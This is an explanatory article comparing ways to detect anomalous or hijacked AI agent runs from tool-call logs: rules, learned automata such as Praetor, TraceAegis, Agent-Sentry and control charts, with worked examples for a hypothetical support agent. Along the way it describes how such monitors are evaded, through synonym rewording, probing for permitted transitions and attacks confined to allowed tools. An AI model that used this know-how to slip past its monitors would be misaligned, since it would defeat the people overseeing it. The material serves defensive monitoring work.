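# Anomaly detection for AI agent behaviour: rules, control charts, isolation forests and sequence models compared

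## What an agent's record contains and how a detector is scored

Anomaly detection is the search for observations that differ markedly from what is normal in a given setting. Banks use it to find fraudulent payments, engineers use it to find failing machines, and computer-security researchers began using it in the 1980s to find intruders in system logs. More recently, researchers have applied it to AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works on a task by calling tools, such as a mail client or a database, and reads each result before choosing the next call. Agents sometimes get stuck, misuse tools, or obey instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page or an e-mail, an attack called indirect prompt injection. An agent can act only through its tools, so the log of its tool calls should contain evidence of any of these problems.

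Four families of methods can find anomalies in that log. Rules state in advance what an agent may do. Control charts, which come from factory quality control, track a number such as the length of a run and raise an alarm when it strays too far from its usual level. Isolation forests measure how easily random splits of the data separate one run from the rest. Sequence models learn to predict or reproduce the series of calls and flag whatever they predict badly. The methods differ in how often they raise false alarms, what training data they need and how an operator sets the alert threshold.

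### The trace

A run is an agent's work on one task from start to finish, and a trace is the recorded sequence of that run's tool calls. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, write a trace as τ = (s₁, …, sₘ). Each step sₜ = (aₜ, uₜ, oₜ) consists of the tool's name aₜ, the arguments uₜ the agent passed and the observation oₜ the tool returned.

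Logging software adds the time to each record. In the reference for its Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, OpenAI calls the timed record of one operation a "span". The operation can be a tool execution, a call to the model or a whole agent run. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) gives an example with five spans nested under a research assistant's run: the model decides to search, a search tool runs, the model reasons about the results, a summarising tool runs, and the model writes its answer.

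Real logs often contain less than the formal definition includes. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does, and many monitoring products follow it. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists the tool's name as a recommended field, but the arguments and result are opt-in and carry a warning about sensitive information. A team that accepts the defaults will know that the agent sent an e-mail, and when, but not to whom. The conventions are also unfinished, with no official release as of 21 August 2026 (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*).

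Some detectors need more than a trace. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) describes MindGuard, which reads the attention weights inside the language model and so cannot be used with closed models. The detector in *TraceAegis* (2025) needs only each tool's input and output and the order of the calls, all of which a gateway between the agent and its tools can log. It is limited to this data because the people monitoring the agent may never see its prompts or reasoning.

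### An invented support agent

A hypothetical customer-support agent can show where the methods differ. The company that runs it gives it four tools: search_tickets, read_ticket, draft_reply and send_reply. The agent makes 10,000 runs a day. A run averages 6 calls with a standard deviation of 2, and a typical one goes search, read, search, read, draft, send. The company also stores past runs that it assumes are normal, called the benign baseline. A detector learns from this baseline or uses it to set its limits.

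Four test runs depart from the baseline:

- LOOP has 40 calls, which is 17 standard deviations above the mean.
- NEW TOOL includes one call to export_all, a tool that occurs nowhere in the baseline.
- ORDER has send_reply before read_ticket, so the agent answers a ticket it has not yet read.
- RECIPIENT has the usual tools, order and length, but the reply goes to an outside address that has nothing to do with the ticket.

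### Counts, sequences and embeddings

The crudest way to read a trace is to count the calls to each tool. The typical run above becomes (2, 2, 1, 1), for two searches, two reads, one draft and one reply. Abbasi and colleagues also computed ten features of general behaviour that name no tool, among them the length of the run, the variety of tools, the share of calls that write something and the length of the observations. Counts and features like these give each run a fixed row of numbers, which isolation forests in their usual form need. But counting loses the order of the calls, so the ORDER run also becomes (2, 2, 1, 1) if it makes the same six calls as the typical run.

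A less obvious problem with counting is that it can also miss calls to unfamiliar tools. The counts that Abbasi and colleagues used have one column for each tool in the training data, so a call to any other tool is not counted, and a run that uses only unfamiliar tools becomes a row of zeros. Such counts omit the export_all call in NEW TOOL unless they include an extra column for tools not in the training data.

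Keeping the tool names in sequence makes ORDER visible. Abbasi and colleagues fed such sequences to a gated recurrent unit, a small neural network that reads one item at a time and keeps a memory of earlier items. They used one symbol for all unknown tools. RECIPIENT still goes undetected because its sequence of names matches that of a normal run exactly.

To catch RECIPIENT, a detector needs the arguments, which usually means reading text. Abbasi and colleagues wrote out each step as the tool's name, its arguments and its observation, then passed the result through a sentence encoder. The encoder turns text into an embedding, a vector of numbers, with similar texts close together. The input now includes the address, but the detector may still miss it, because one address is only a few characters in a long passage and may barely change the vector. Another drawback of reading text is that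 the observations include any instructions an attacker has planted, so the attacker writes part of the detector's input.

| Test run | Counts per run | Sequence of tool names | Embeddings of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOOP | Visible | Visible | Visible if the detector takes in the whole run |
| NEW TOOL | Visible only with a column for unknown tools | Visible as an unknown symbol | Visible as an unfamiliar name |
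| ORDER | Invisible | Visible | Visible if the detector keeps the steps in order |
| RECIPIENT | Invisible | Invisible | Present in the data if the log includes arguments |

### Unusual does not mean harmful

The test runs are unusual in different ways, which affects the choice of method. LOOP has a single odd value, its length. NEW TOOL also has a single odd value, a count that was always zero and is now one. A run can also be odd only in how it combines ordinary values. For example, the agent may often make nine calls and may often finish in five seconds, but never both in the same run. ORDER has ordinary calls in an odd order.

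RECIPIENT is harder to detect because nothing about the behaviour is strange in itself. The same reply to the same address would be right if the ticket had come from there, so a detector that does not know the task has little evidence that anything is wrong. *TrajAD* (2026), a study of errors in agents' runs, lists redundant steps as a common anomaly, along with invented tool parameters and infinite loops. Redundant steps are a milder version of the same problem, because each is plausible where it occurs and wasteful only in view of the whole run.

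None of these departures proves that anything bad has happened. In LOOP, the agent may just be working on a difficult ticket, and the developers may have released export_all that morning. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) described anomaly detection as treating everything unusual for a given user or computer as suspect and worth a closer look, and the method can't establish more than that. Harmful runs can also look normal. RECIPIENT, which may leak a customer's data, looks the most normal of the four.

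Test sets for agent detectors sometimes include "hard negatives", which are harmless runs that resemble attacks. Abbasi and colleagues found that their detectors based on behaviour, tool counts and call sequences all flagged hard negatives more often than plainly benign runs. A false-alarm figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which harmless runs were tested.

### Recall, false-positive rate and precision

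A detector gives each run an anomaly score, which is higher for more unusual runs, and raises an alert when the score reaches a threshold. Some detectors do this while the agent is still working. *TrajAD*, for example, can halt a run before its next step. Abbasi and colleagues scored each run only after it had finished, so their detectors could not catch a hijack in progress.

Four quantities describe how well the alerts match the truth:

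- Recall is the share of truly bad runs that the detector flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of benign runs that it flags.
- Precision is the share of its alerts that are true.
- Prevalence is the share of all runs that are truly bad.

People often confuse the false-positive rate with the share of alerts that are false. The denominators differ. The false-positive rate divides false alerts by all the benign runs, of which there are usually a great many, while precision divides true alerts by all the alerts. Prevalence connects them:

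precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

The numerator is the share of all runs that are bad and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are benign and flagged anyway.

If 1% of the support agent's 10,000 daily runs are bad, a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate flags 90 of the 100 bad runs and 495 of the 9,900 benign ones. The operator gets 585 alerts, of which 90 are real, so precision is about 15%. At five minutes per alert, checking takes nearly 49 hours per day, and about 41 of those hours are spent on benign runs.

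On a test set that is half bad runs and half benign ones, the same detector has a precision of about 95%. This matters when reading published results, because attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples in the evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited. The next table keeps recall at 90% and varies the other two quantities.

| Prevalence | Precision at a 5% false-positive rate | At 1% | At 0.1% |
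|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 15% | 48% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 8.3% | 47% |

When prevalence is low, cutting the false-positive rate can improve precision much more than raising recall. At 1% prevalence, a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate has a precision of 15%. Raising recall to 100% increases precision to only 17%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 1% and keeping recall at 90% increases it to 48%. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* cites an earlier classifier of agent traces with a false-positive rate of 66.7% on benign data. At 1% prevalence, a detector with that rate would have a precision of 1.5% even if it caught every attack.

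### The base-rate argument

Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 1999, starting from a medical example. In it, a test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive still has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because there are so many healthy people that false positives far outnumber true ones. Overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy.

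Axelsson then imagined a small computer site that writes 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records, so the prevalence per record is 2 in 100,000. With perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of alarms are real. Lowering recall to a more realistic 70% reduces that share only to 58%. But if the false-positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, even with perfect recall. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector, and doubted that existing systems could get it low enough.

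The site and its two intrusions a day are hypothetical, and the claim about people is weaker than the arithmetic. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (journal version, 2000) acknowledged that nobody had run experiments on how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate. It relied instead on studies of plant control rooms, which seemed to indicate that most operators have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. If the same holds for people who review agents' runs, most of them would not trust the support agent's detector, because at 15% precision 85% of its alerts are false.

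The false-positive rate also depends on the unit being scored. Axelsson counted in groups of audit records and assumed one group per attack, but acknowledged that this fits poorly when an intruder uses a stolen identity over a long period. For agents, the unit is usually a step or a run. A false-positive rate of 5% per step is much worse than 5% per run. If a benign run has six steps, any one of which can trigger an alert, and the errors are independent, a detector with a 5% per-step rate flags 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%, of such runs.

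### AUROC

All the figures so far are for a single threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall, but it also raises the false-positive rate. A detector that flags everything has 100% recall and a 100% false-positive rate. Axelsson's example is a rule that classifies anything with a large red nose as a clown, which finds every clown but also flags Rudolph the reindeer. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate over all thresholds. An operator has to choose one point on this curve, often with too few known bad runs to tell where the curve lies.

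Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, the AUROC. This equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad run scores above a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Suppose two bad runs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three benign runs score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The bad run scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one bad and one benign run, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

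AUROC is useful for comparing detectors before anyone has chosen a threshold, but it is a poor guide to the alerts an operator will see. Recall and the false-positive rate are each computed within one class of run, so prevalence does not affect the curve or its area. The area also includes parts of the curve where the false-positive rate is far higher than any operator would accept. In tests by Abbasi and colleagues, a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of 0.076 at a prevalence of 2%, or about twelve false alerts for every true one.

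## Rules and lists of permitted behaviour

A run either fits a rule or breaks it. People write some rules by hand, based on what they know about the agent's job. Software can also list everything the agent did in the benign baseline and flag anything not on the list. Handwritten rules need no training data, but someone has to think of them. Learned lists take less thought, but they raise a false alarm whenever a legitimate run includes something absent from the baseline.

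### Written rules

The developers of the support agent could write four rules before it has handled a single ticket:

- The agent may call only search_tickets, read_ticket, draft_reply and send_reply.
- A reply may go only to the address from which the ticket came.
- The agent may not call send_reply until read_ticket has returned the ticket.
- A run may not exceed 20 calls.

A program between the agent and its tools checks each call. In *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026), the program can allow the call, deny it, ask a person for approval, or transform it, for example by redacting sensitive text.

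Checking one call often requires a record of the others. A send_reply call with a valid address and a polite message is well formed in any run, but it breaks the order rule if the agent hasn't read the ticket. *LEANGUARD* (2026) separates whether a call is well formed from whether it is permitted, which can depend on the state of the database, earlier actions, what the user has seen and any prior authorisation. Its checker runs in Lean, a programming language that supports mathematical proofs, and comes with a proof that it admits a call only if the policy allows it, though the proof can't show that the policy itself is sensible.

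*MENTOR* (2026) expresses order rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for conditions on a whole sequence. The support agent's order rule can take the form

(¬send_reply) W read_ticket

where ¬ means "not" and W means "unless and until". A run passes if it never sends a reply, or if it reads a ticket before it sends one. For arguments, *MENTOR* uses a solver, a program that tests whether values satisfy a set of logical constraints.

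Fixed rules have trouble with ordinary language. Suppose a customer writes in the ticket, "Please answer at my work address instead." A rule that compares the two addresses will block the correct reply. *MENTOR* therefore adds a component that reads the tools' outputs and labels them with facts that the rules can use. This makes the rules more flexible, but their results depend on whether the labels are right.

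### Sliding windows

The simplest learned list contains the tools in the baseline. It catches NEW TOOL but not ORDER, which uses only familiar tools. Forrest, Hofmeyr, Somayaji and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, introduced a way to list short sequences instead. They monitored system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system, such as a request to open a file. The same method works for tool calls:

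1. Choose a window length, say three calls.
2. Slide the window along every benign run, one call at a time, and store each distinct triple. The typical run (search, read, search, read, draft, send) yields four triples: search–read–search, read–search–read, search–read–draft and read–draft–send.
3. Slide the same window along a new run and look up each triple.
4. Take the share of unfamiliar triples as the run's anomaly score.

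Suppose the ORDER run goes search, send, read, search, read, draft. Two of its four triples, search–send–read and send–read–search, are not in the list, so the score is 2/4, or 0.5. An operator can raise an alert at the first unfamiliar triple or wait until the score reaches a higher threshold.

For each call, the 1996 version recorded which calls had followed it one place later, two places later and so on, up to the length of the window. This takes slightly less memory, but it can accept a window that never occurred in the baseline if each of its pairs did.

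### Automata with limits on arguments

A finite automaton defines permitted behaviour as a set of states connected by transitions, each labelled with a tool's name. A call that matches a transition from the current state moves the run to the next state, and a call with no matching transition is a violation. The list of triples already amounts to an automaton, in which the last two calls are the state and each stored triple is a transition. Writing out the automaton explicitly allows each transition to have further conditions.

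Dang (2026), in *Enforcing Benign Trajectories*, used this idea to build Praetor, a firewall that blocks unfamiliar tool calls as the agent makes them. Its state consists of the latest tool and up to three tools before it, so reading a ticket at the start of a session differs from reading one after writing a summary. For each transition, Praetor collects the arguments in the baseline and derives limits:

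- A number must lie within the observed range, plus a margin.
- A value from a fixed set must be one that the baseline contains.
- The embedding of a piece of text must lie close enough to the average embedding of the baseline's texts. The permitted distance is that of the farthest baseline text, plus a margin.
- Sensitive arguments, such as file paths, must match a known value exactly.

Praetor then deletes any state with fewer than three observed outgoing transitions, because so few examples give unreliable limits. A customer-service agent with 15 tools has 15⁴ = 50,625 possible states, but the automaton built from 500 benign traces had only 450. From each state, the agent could call an average of 1.8 tools.

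Dang tested Praetor on simulated attacks. In three structured workflows (customer service, operating-system automation and database administration), 79.0% of attacks succeeded with no defence and 2.2% with Praetor. With Praetor, attacks succeeded more often against agents whose work varies more (8.6% for a travel planner and 12.6% for a research agent). Varied benign behaviour adds more transitions to the map, which gives an attacker more routes.

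Checking the order of tool calls blocked more attacks than checking the list of permitted tools. Praetor blocked 1,000 multi-step attempts to steal data from the customer-service agent, 42% because the final tool was unfamiliar and 58% because a familiar tool appeared at the wrong point. For the operating-system agent, which has 45 tools, a familiar tool at the wrong point accounted for 85%. But Abbasi and colleagues point out that the benign traces and the attacks came from different collections. Praetor may have blocked some attacks because of differences between the collections rather than anything malicious.

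The limits on arguments matter when an attack follows a permitted sequence of calls. Dang joined the endings of attacks to 1,000 benign beginnings, and 14 of the results fitted the automaton, but the argument limits stopped all 14. An attacker given 100 attempts to learn which calls Praetor would allow recovered 88% of the permitted transitions but succeeded in only 1.2% of attacks. The limits on text are the weak point, since rewording with synonyms evaded them 18% of the time when nobody maintained them. Dang concluded that exact matching of sensitive arguments has to be the last line of defence.

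### Why rare behaviour raises false alarms

A learned list treats "absent from the baseline" as "not permitted", yet any baseline omits some legitimate behaviour. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the rate at which new behaviour will appear:

probability that the next observation is new ≈ n₁ / N

Here N is the number of observations and n₁ is the number of types that occur exactly once. The formula works because, if we remove one observation at random and treat it as the next to arrive, it is new to the remaining data only if it was the only one of its type. This is true of n₁ of the N observations.

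Suppose the support agent's baseline has 1,000 runs with five transitions each, for a total of 5,000 transitions, 30 of which occur only once. The next transition is new with probability 30/5,000, or 0.6%. A benign run with five transitions has a 1 − 0.994⁵ ≈ 3% chance of containing at least one new transition. If 9,900 of the day's 10,000 runs are benign, the list flags about 290 of them. Even if it also flags all 100 bad runs, precision is only about 25%.

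The 3% figure depends on new transitions occurring independently. They often occur together, because one odd call in the middle of a run creates two new transitions, one into the call and one out of it. If the 30 transitions seen only once fall in pairs in 15 runs, the share of runs with a new transition is closer to 1.5%. An operator can avoid assuming independence by counting the baseline runs that contain a transition found in no other run, then dividing by the total number of baseline runs. Both estimates are valid only while future runs resemble the baseline, so they fail when developers deploy a new version of the agent.

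Doubling the baseline to 10,000 transitions halves the rate only if the number of transitions seen only once stays at 30, and a larger baseline usually adds new rare ones. Longer windows raise the rate because they split the same data into more types, each with fewer examples. In Dang's tests, Praetor caused 2.0% of benign tasks to fail when its states included three previous calls, 3.2% with four and 7.1% with five. But shorter histories missed attacks that opened with three ordinary calls. All of these attacks got through with a history of one call, 45% with two and none with three. The choice of three may therefore partly reflect how Dang built the attacks.

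The 2.0% figure is the share of tasks that failed because Praetor blocked a necessary call. It is not quite a false-positive rate, which would also include benign runs that hit a block and recovered. It is also imprecise. Dang set aside 100 benign traces for testing, and if the figure comes from those alone, it represents two failures, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 7%.

### Learning rules from structure and origin

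Ignoring differences in order that don't matter can reduce false alarms. A clinic agent may refer a patient with ankle pain and anxiety to orthopaedics and then to psychiatry, or the other way round. A list of windows covers both orders only if it was built from runs that contain both. *TraceAegis* sorts tools into levels and puts tools that occur in either order on the same level. It then splits the run into two units, one leading to each department, and flags a new run if any of its units is unfamiliar.

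If all the units are familiar, *TraceAegis* checks whether each one fits the conditions under which it occurs in the baseline. A language model has already summarised these conditions, such as knee or arm pain before a referral to orthopaedics. Referring a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department would break them, even though the sequence of tools is normal.

The results depended heavily on the language model. Across two scenarios and five models, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 0.739 to 0.965. The published precision and recall imply false-positive rates from about 1% to 36%. The best result, in the clinic scenario, had a false-positive rate of about 3% and 96% recall. Its precision was 97% because about half of the test runs were anomalous; if only 1% were, precision would fall to about 23%. Without the levels, the best model's F1 fell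 from 0.965 to 0.756. In a separate exercise at a technology company, *TraceAegis* caught 132 of 140 runs in which testers had disturbed the order of the calls.

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) records whether each argument in a call came from the user's request, a trusted tool or an untrusted source such as an incoming e-mail. It then applies eleven handmade tests to this record. One gives a warning when an action immediately follows one that never preceded it in benign runs, and another gives a confirmation when every sensitive value appears word for word in the user's request. An automatic search then looks for combinations of test results that occur only on benign calls or only on malicious ones, so the method needs labelled attacks as well as a benign baseline.

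Calls that these rules can't settle are checked against an allowlist of argument values from benign runs, and a language model compares any that are still unclear with the user's request. Sequeira and colleagues also tried replacing the rules with XGBoost, a classifier made of many small decision trees, and tested both versions on runs held out from training.

| Version of Agent-Sentry | Test data | False-positive rate | Attacks blocked |
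|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 5,380 generated runs | 10.7% | 95.3% |
| XGBoost | 5,380 generated runs | 3.6% | 96.8% |
| Rules | 670 runs on handwritten tasks | 12.9% | 93.2% |
| XGBoost | 670 runs on handwritten tasks | 30.9% | 91.2% |

XGBoost did better than the rules when it had plenty of data. The smaller set had only 126 benign runs across seven agents, which was too few for the classifier but enough for the rules, because people had largely designed them in advance. On the larger set, the rules sent 31.0% of decisions to the language model, compared with 3.1% for XGBoost.

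The paper's headline figures for the smaller set are better, with 95.1% of benign runs allowed and 94.3% of attacks blocked. Sequeira and colleagues got these figures by fitting the rules and the allowlist on the same runs they used for testing, because rival systems had also been given full knowledge of the environment. This hides the error that the Good–Turing estimate measures, since those runs contain no transitions missing from the baseline. On held-out runs, the false-positive rate rose from 4.9% to 12.9%.

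### What nobody foresaw

Rules that state what an agent is entitled to do and forbid the rest can catch attacks that nobody anticipated. For example, they forbid a call to export_all because it isn't one of the support agent's four tools. *TraceAegis* argues for learning rules from data because writing comprehensive ones takes a lot of work and still leaves gaps. This common objection to written rules is convincing against rules that forbid known attacks, but much less so against lists of permitted behaviour.

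Detecting a breach of entitlement requires no statistics, because a single call to a forbidden tool breaks the rule, regardless of how many came before. If a list of permitted behaviour is learned from past activity, and that activity included an attack, the list will permit the same attack from then on.

Entitlement rules miss attacks that use only what the agent is allowed to use, as many attacks do. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* found that attacks mostly change the content of tool calls, not the sequence of tools. On tasks absent from the training data, detectors had an AUROC of about 0.64 when given tool names and other metadata, and 0.89 when given the text of arguments and responses.

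Rules about arguments can close part of this gap, but sometimes the same value is right in one task and wrong in another. In an example from Sequeira and colleagues, the user asks the agent to e-mail Lily in some tasks. In another task, the user asks it only to delete a calendar event, but a planted instruction makes it e-mail Lily as well. A fixed list of permitted addresses must either include hers and let the attack through or omit it and block legitimate e-mails. When Sequeira and colleagues tested Progent, a system that enforces written policies, it blocked 97.7% of attacks in their larger data set but also about 31% of benign runs. They were comparing it with their own system, and a different policy might have done better, but the result shows that written rules can raise many false alarms too.

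This problem is easier for the support agent. Its rule compares the reply's address with the address on the ticket, so it needs no list of acceptable customers. Lily's case requires a comparison with what the user asked for in ordinary language, and Agent-Sentry needs its language model to make that comparison.

### The four test runs and the upkeep

The table applies the support agent's four written rules and three kinds of learned list to the test runs.

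| Test run | Written rules | List of tools | Windows or automaton | Automaton with argument limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOOP | Yes, through the 20-call limit | No | No, if the repeated steps are familiar | No, if the steps and arguments are familiar |
| NEW TOOL | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ORDER | Yes | No | Yes, unless the baseline contains that order | Yes, unless the baseline contains that order |
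| RECIPIENT | Yes, if the checker can see both addresses | No | No | Only with exact matching, which also flags new customers |

Automata miss LOOP partly by design. Agents often retry a search several times, so Praetor permits such cycles to avoid blocking ordinary retries. Once a cycle is in the map, the agent can repeat it forty times. For RECIPIENT, an exact list of past addresses works for an agent that pays the same few suppliers, but it works less well for the support agent, because most of its customers may be writing for the first time.

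Someone has to edit written rules whenever the agent's duties change. Until a newly approved tool is added to the list, every use of it raises an alert. Learned lists need fresh data, and somebody has to decide which data to trust. Praetor puts blocked calls that a person has approved into a queue and adds them to the automaton overnight, so an attacker can't widen the list just by repeating a call. But at five minutes per alert, a reviewer would need about 24 hours to check the support agent's 290 daily false alarms. Praetor's limits on text also depend on a particular embedding model, so an operator who changes that model has to recompute them all.

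In *TraceAegis*, new data can add relations between tools but never cancel earlier ones, so an obsolete sequence stays acceptable until someone rebuilds the rules from a cleaner baseline. Numerical limits can also become outdated. The 20-call rule stops a run of 40 calls, but if the support agent's average run slowly grows from six calls to nine, every run may stay within the limit while the cost rises by half.

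## Control charts

A control chart can reveal a gradual rise in the support agent's calls per run that never breaks the 20-call rule. It compares each new value with the mean and spread of past ones, and some charts also add up small deviations until the total is large enough to notice. Walter Shewhart, a physicist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, introduced the first control charts in the 1920s for manufacturing. Manufactured items always vary a little, and Shewhart wanted engineers to look for a cause only when a measurement fell outside that normal variation.

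### Shewhart charts

To build a Shewhart chart for the support agent, an operator picks a number to track, such as calls per run, and computes its mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ over a stable period. The usual limits are μ₀ ± 3σ₀. With a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, the limits are 0 and 12, so a run with 13 or more calls raises an alarm.

If the values follow a normal distribution, 0.135% of them fall beyond each limit, or 0.27% in total. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a page from a maker of statistical software, converts this into an average run length of 1/0.0027, or about 370. This is the expected number of observations before the chart raises an alarm, and is unrelated to an agent's run. At 10,000 runs a day, the support agent's chart would raise 27 false alarms a day, which would take a little over two hours to check at five minutes each. But the normal distribution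 puts half of those alarms below the lower limit, where a run would have to make a negative number of calls, so it is a doubtful model of the number of calls per run.

False alarms occur once every 370 observations on average, but the waiting time varies a lot. The chance of at least one in the first 100 observations is 1 − 0.9973¹⁰⁰, or about 24%.

### CUSUM and moving averages

If the support agent's average rises by one standard deviation, from six calls to eight, each run has only about a 2.3% chance of exceeding 12 calls. The Shewhart chart therefore takes about 44 runs on average to raise an alarm. Most of the runs before then are a little long, but the chart tests each value separately, so this pattern doesn't trigger an alarm.

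The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds these small excesses together. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the formula as

Cₜ⁺ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁⁺ + yₜ − k), where yₜ = (xₜ − μ₀)/σ₀

Here xₜ is the latest value and yₜ is its distance from the mean in standard deviations. Subtracting the allowance k each time stops ordinary variation from building up. The sum starts at zero and never goes below zero, and the chart raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a limit h. A second sum, Cₜ⁻, uses −yₜ in place of yₜ to detect falls in the mean.

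Common settings are k = 0.5 and h = 5. With these settings, runs of 8, 7, 9, 8, 10, 8, 9 and 8 calls bring the upper sum to 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2, 3.5, 4, 5 and 5.5. The eighth run raises an alarm, although no run comes near 12 calls.

According to the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026), the best k is half the shift the operator wants to detect. With that k, a CUSUM detects the shift sooner, on average, than any other chart with the same average run length between false alarms. The operator then picks h to keep false alarms tolerably rare. Both settings are in units of σ₀, but *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025), which applies a CUSUM to image classifiers, notes that research on drift in machine-learning models rarely discusses the variation that σ₀ measures.

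The next table gives average run lengths for independent, normally distributed values.

| Shift in the mean, in standard deviations | Shewhart chart, three-sigma limits | CUSUM, k = 0.5 and h = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

SigmaXL's calculator gives matching figures for the CUSUM, with 465.44 observations between false alarms when there is no shift and 10.38 observations to detect a shift of one standard deviation. The CUSUM detects small shifts much faster than the Shewhart chart and has fewer false alarms, but the Shewhart chart is slightly faster for a shift of three standard deviations, so it makes sense to use both. Starting the CUSUM at h/2 instead of zero cuts the wait for a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.38 observations to 6.35, while the interval between false alarms falls only from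 465 to 430. This could be useful just after a release, when trouble is more likely.

The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart smooths the values:

zₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)zₜ₋₁, starting from z₀ = μ₀

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller λ gives older runs more influence on zₜ. After the first few observations, the standard deviation of zₜ settles at σ₀√(λ/(2 − λ)). With λ = 0.2 this is σ₀/3, so three-sigma limits for the support agent are 4 and 8 calls. If the average jumps to nine calls, zₜ typically passes 8 after about five runs.

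These settings are too sensitive for a busy agent. At 10,000 runs a day, a CUSUM with h = 5 raises about 21 false alarms a day and detects a one-standard-deviation shift in about a minute and a half, which is faster than most operators need. Raising h increases the interval between false alarms exponentially but the detection delay only roughly linearly. By a standard approximation, h = 12 gives an average of about 520,000 runs, or 52 days, between false alarms and a detection delay of about 24 runs.

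The operator could also chart the daily average. In theory, its standard deviation is 2/√10,000 = 0.02 calls, so the chart could detect a rise of a tenth of a call within a day. In practice, the average varies more because customers ask for different things on different days, so the operator should estimate the standard deviation from past daily averages.

### Adding run rules

Operators often make a Shewhart chart more sensitive by adding run rules, such as an alarm whenever eight values in a row fall on the same side of the mean. Each rule also adds false alarms. If a stable process is equally likely to produce a value on either side, eight in a row on the same side will occur after 2⁸ − 1 = 255 observations on average, compared with 370 for a false alarm from the three-sigma limits. The two false-alarm rates roughly add up, so a chart with both rules raises a false alarm about every 150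 observations. For the support agent, that means about 66 a day instead of 27.

Adding the rates gives only an approximation, because the same values can break both rules. Champ and Woodall (1987), in *Exact Results for Shewhart Control Charts with Supplementary Runs Rules*, calculated exact average run lengths with Markov chains. Each state in the chain records the recent pattern, such as three values in a row above the mean. The probabilities of moving between states give the expected number of steps to an alarm.

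### Where agent data break the assumptions

Call counts are rarely normally distributed. A run can't have fewer than zero calls, but a difficult ticket can take dozens, so the distribution has a long right tail. Suppose the counts follow a right-skewed gamma distribution with the same mean of 6 and standard deviation of 2. About 0.7% of healthy runs, or 70 a day, then exceed the upper limit of 12 calls, compared with 13 or 14 a day under a normal distribution. The operator can instead set the limit at a high quantile of the baseline, which requires no assumption about the distribution's shape. Averages over many runs are also closer to normal than single counts.

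Runs may also be correlated. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that successive interactions with a deployed model are dependent because users adapt to earlier responses and tools create feedback loops. In the support agent's case, a slow ticket database might make every run for an hour repeat its searches. If the correlation between neighbouring runs is 0.5 and halves with each further step, the variance of a long sum is three times that of independent runs. A CUSUM will then raise false alarms much more often than at the rates in the table.

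For a Shewhart chart, the effect of correlation depends on how the operator estimates σ₀. A common method uses the differences between neighbouring values, which underestimates σ₀ when neighbours are alike. At a correlation of 0.5, limits that should be three standard deviations from the mean are only about 2.1 away, which raises the false-alarm rate from 0.27% to about 3.4%.

A mixture of tasks can hide an anomaly or cause a false alarm. Suppose three quarters of the tickets are simple questions that take 5 calls on average, and a quarter are refunds that take 9, each with a standard deviation of 1. Together they have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, as before. A simple question that takes 11 calls is six standard deviations above the mean for its type, but it raises no alarm because the shared limit is 12. If a faulty product then raises refunds to half of all tickets, the overall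 mean becomes 7. The CUSUM will probably raise an alarm within a few dozen runs, although the agent still handles each type of ticket the same way. Separate charts for each type solve both problems, but each chart has less data.

New versions of the agent cause a similar problem. agentnorm, an open-source Python library for monitoring agents, includes a detector for large changes in calls per run. When its developer fitted the detector on one population of agents and tested it on an agent outside that population, it flagged 53.6% of that agent's benign runs, since a normal number of calls for one agent may be very unusual for another. The library now starts a new baseline with each version and switches this detector off until there is enough history, so the detector misses these changes for a period after every release. In the developer's tests on simulated runs from an unseen version, the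 library caught none of the 1,000 runs with bursts of extra calls.

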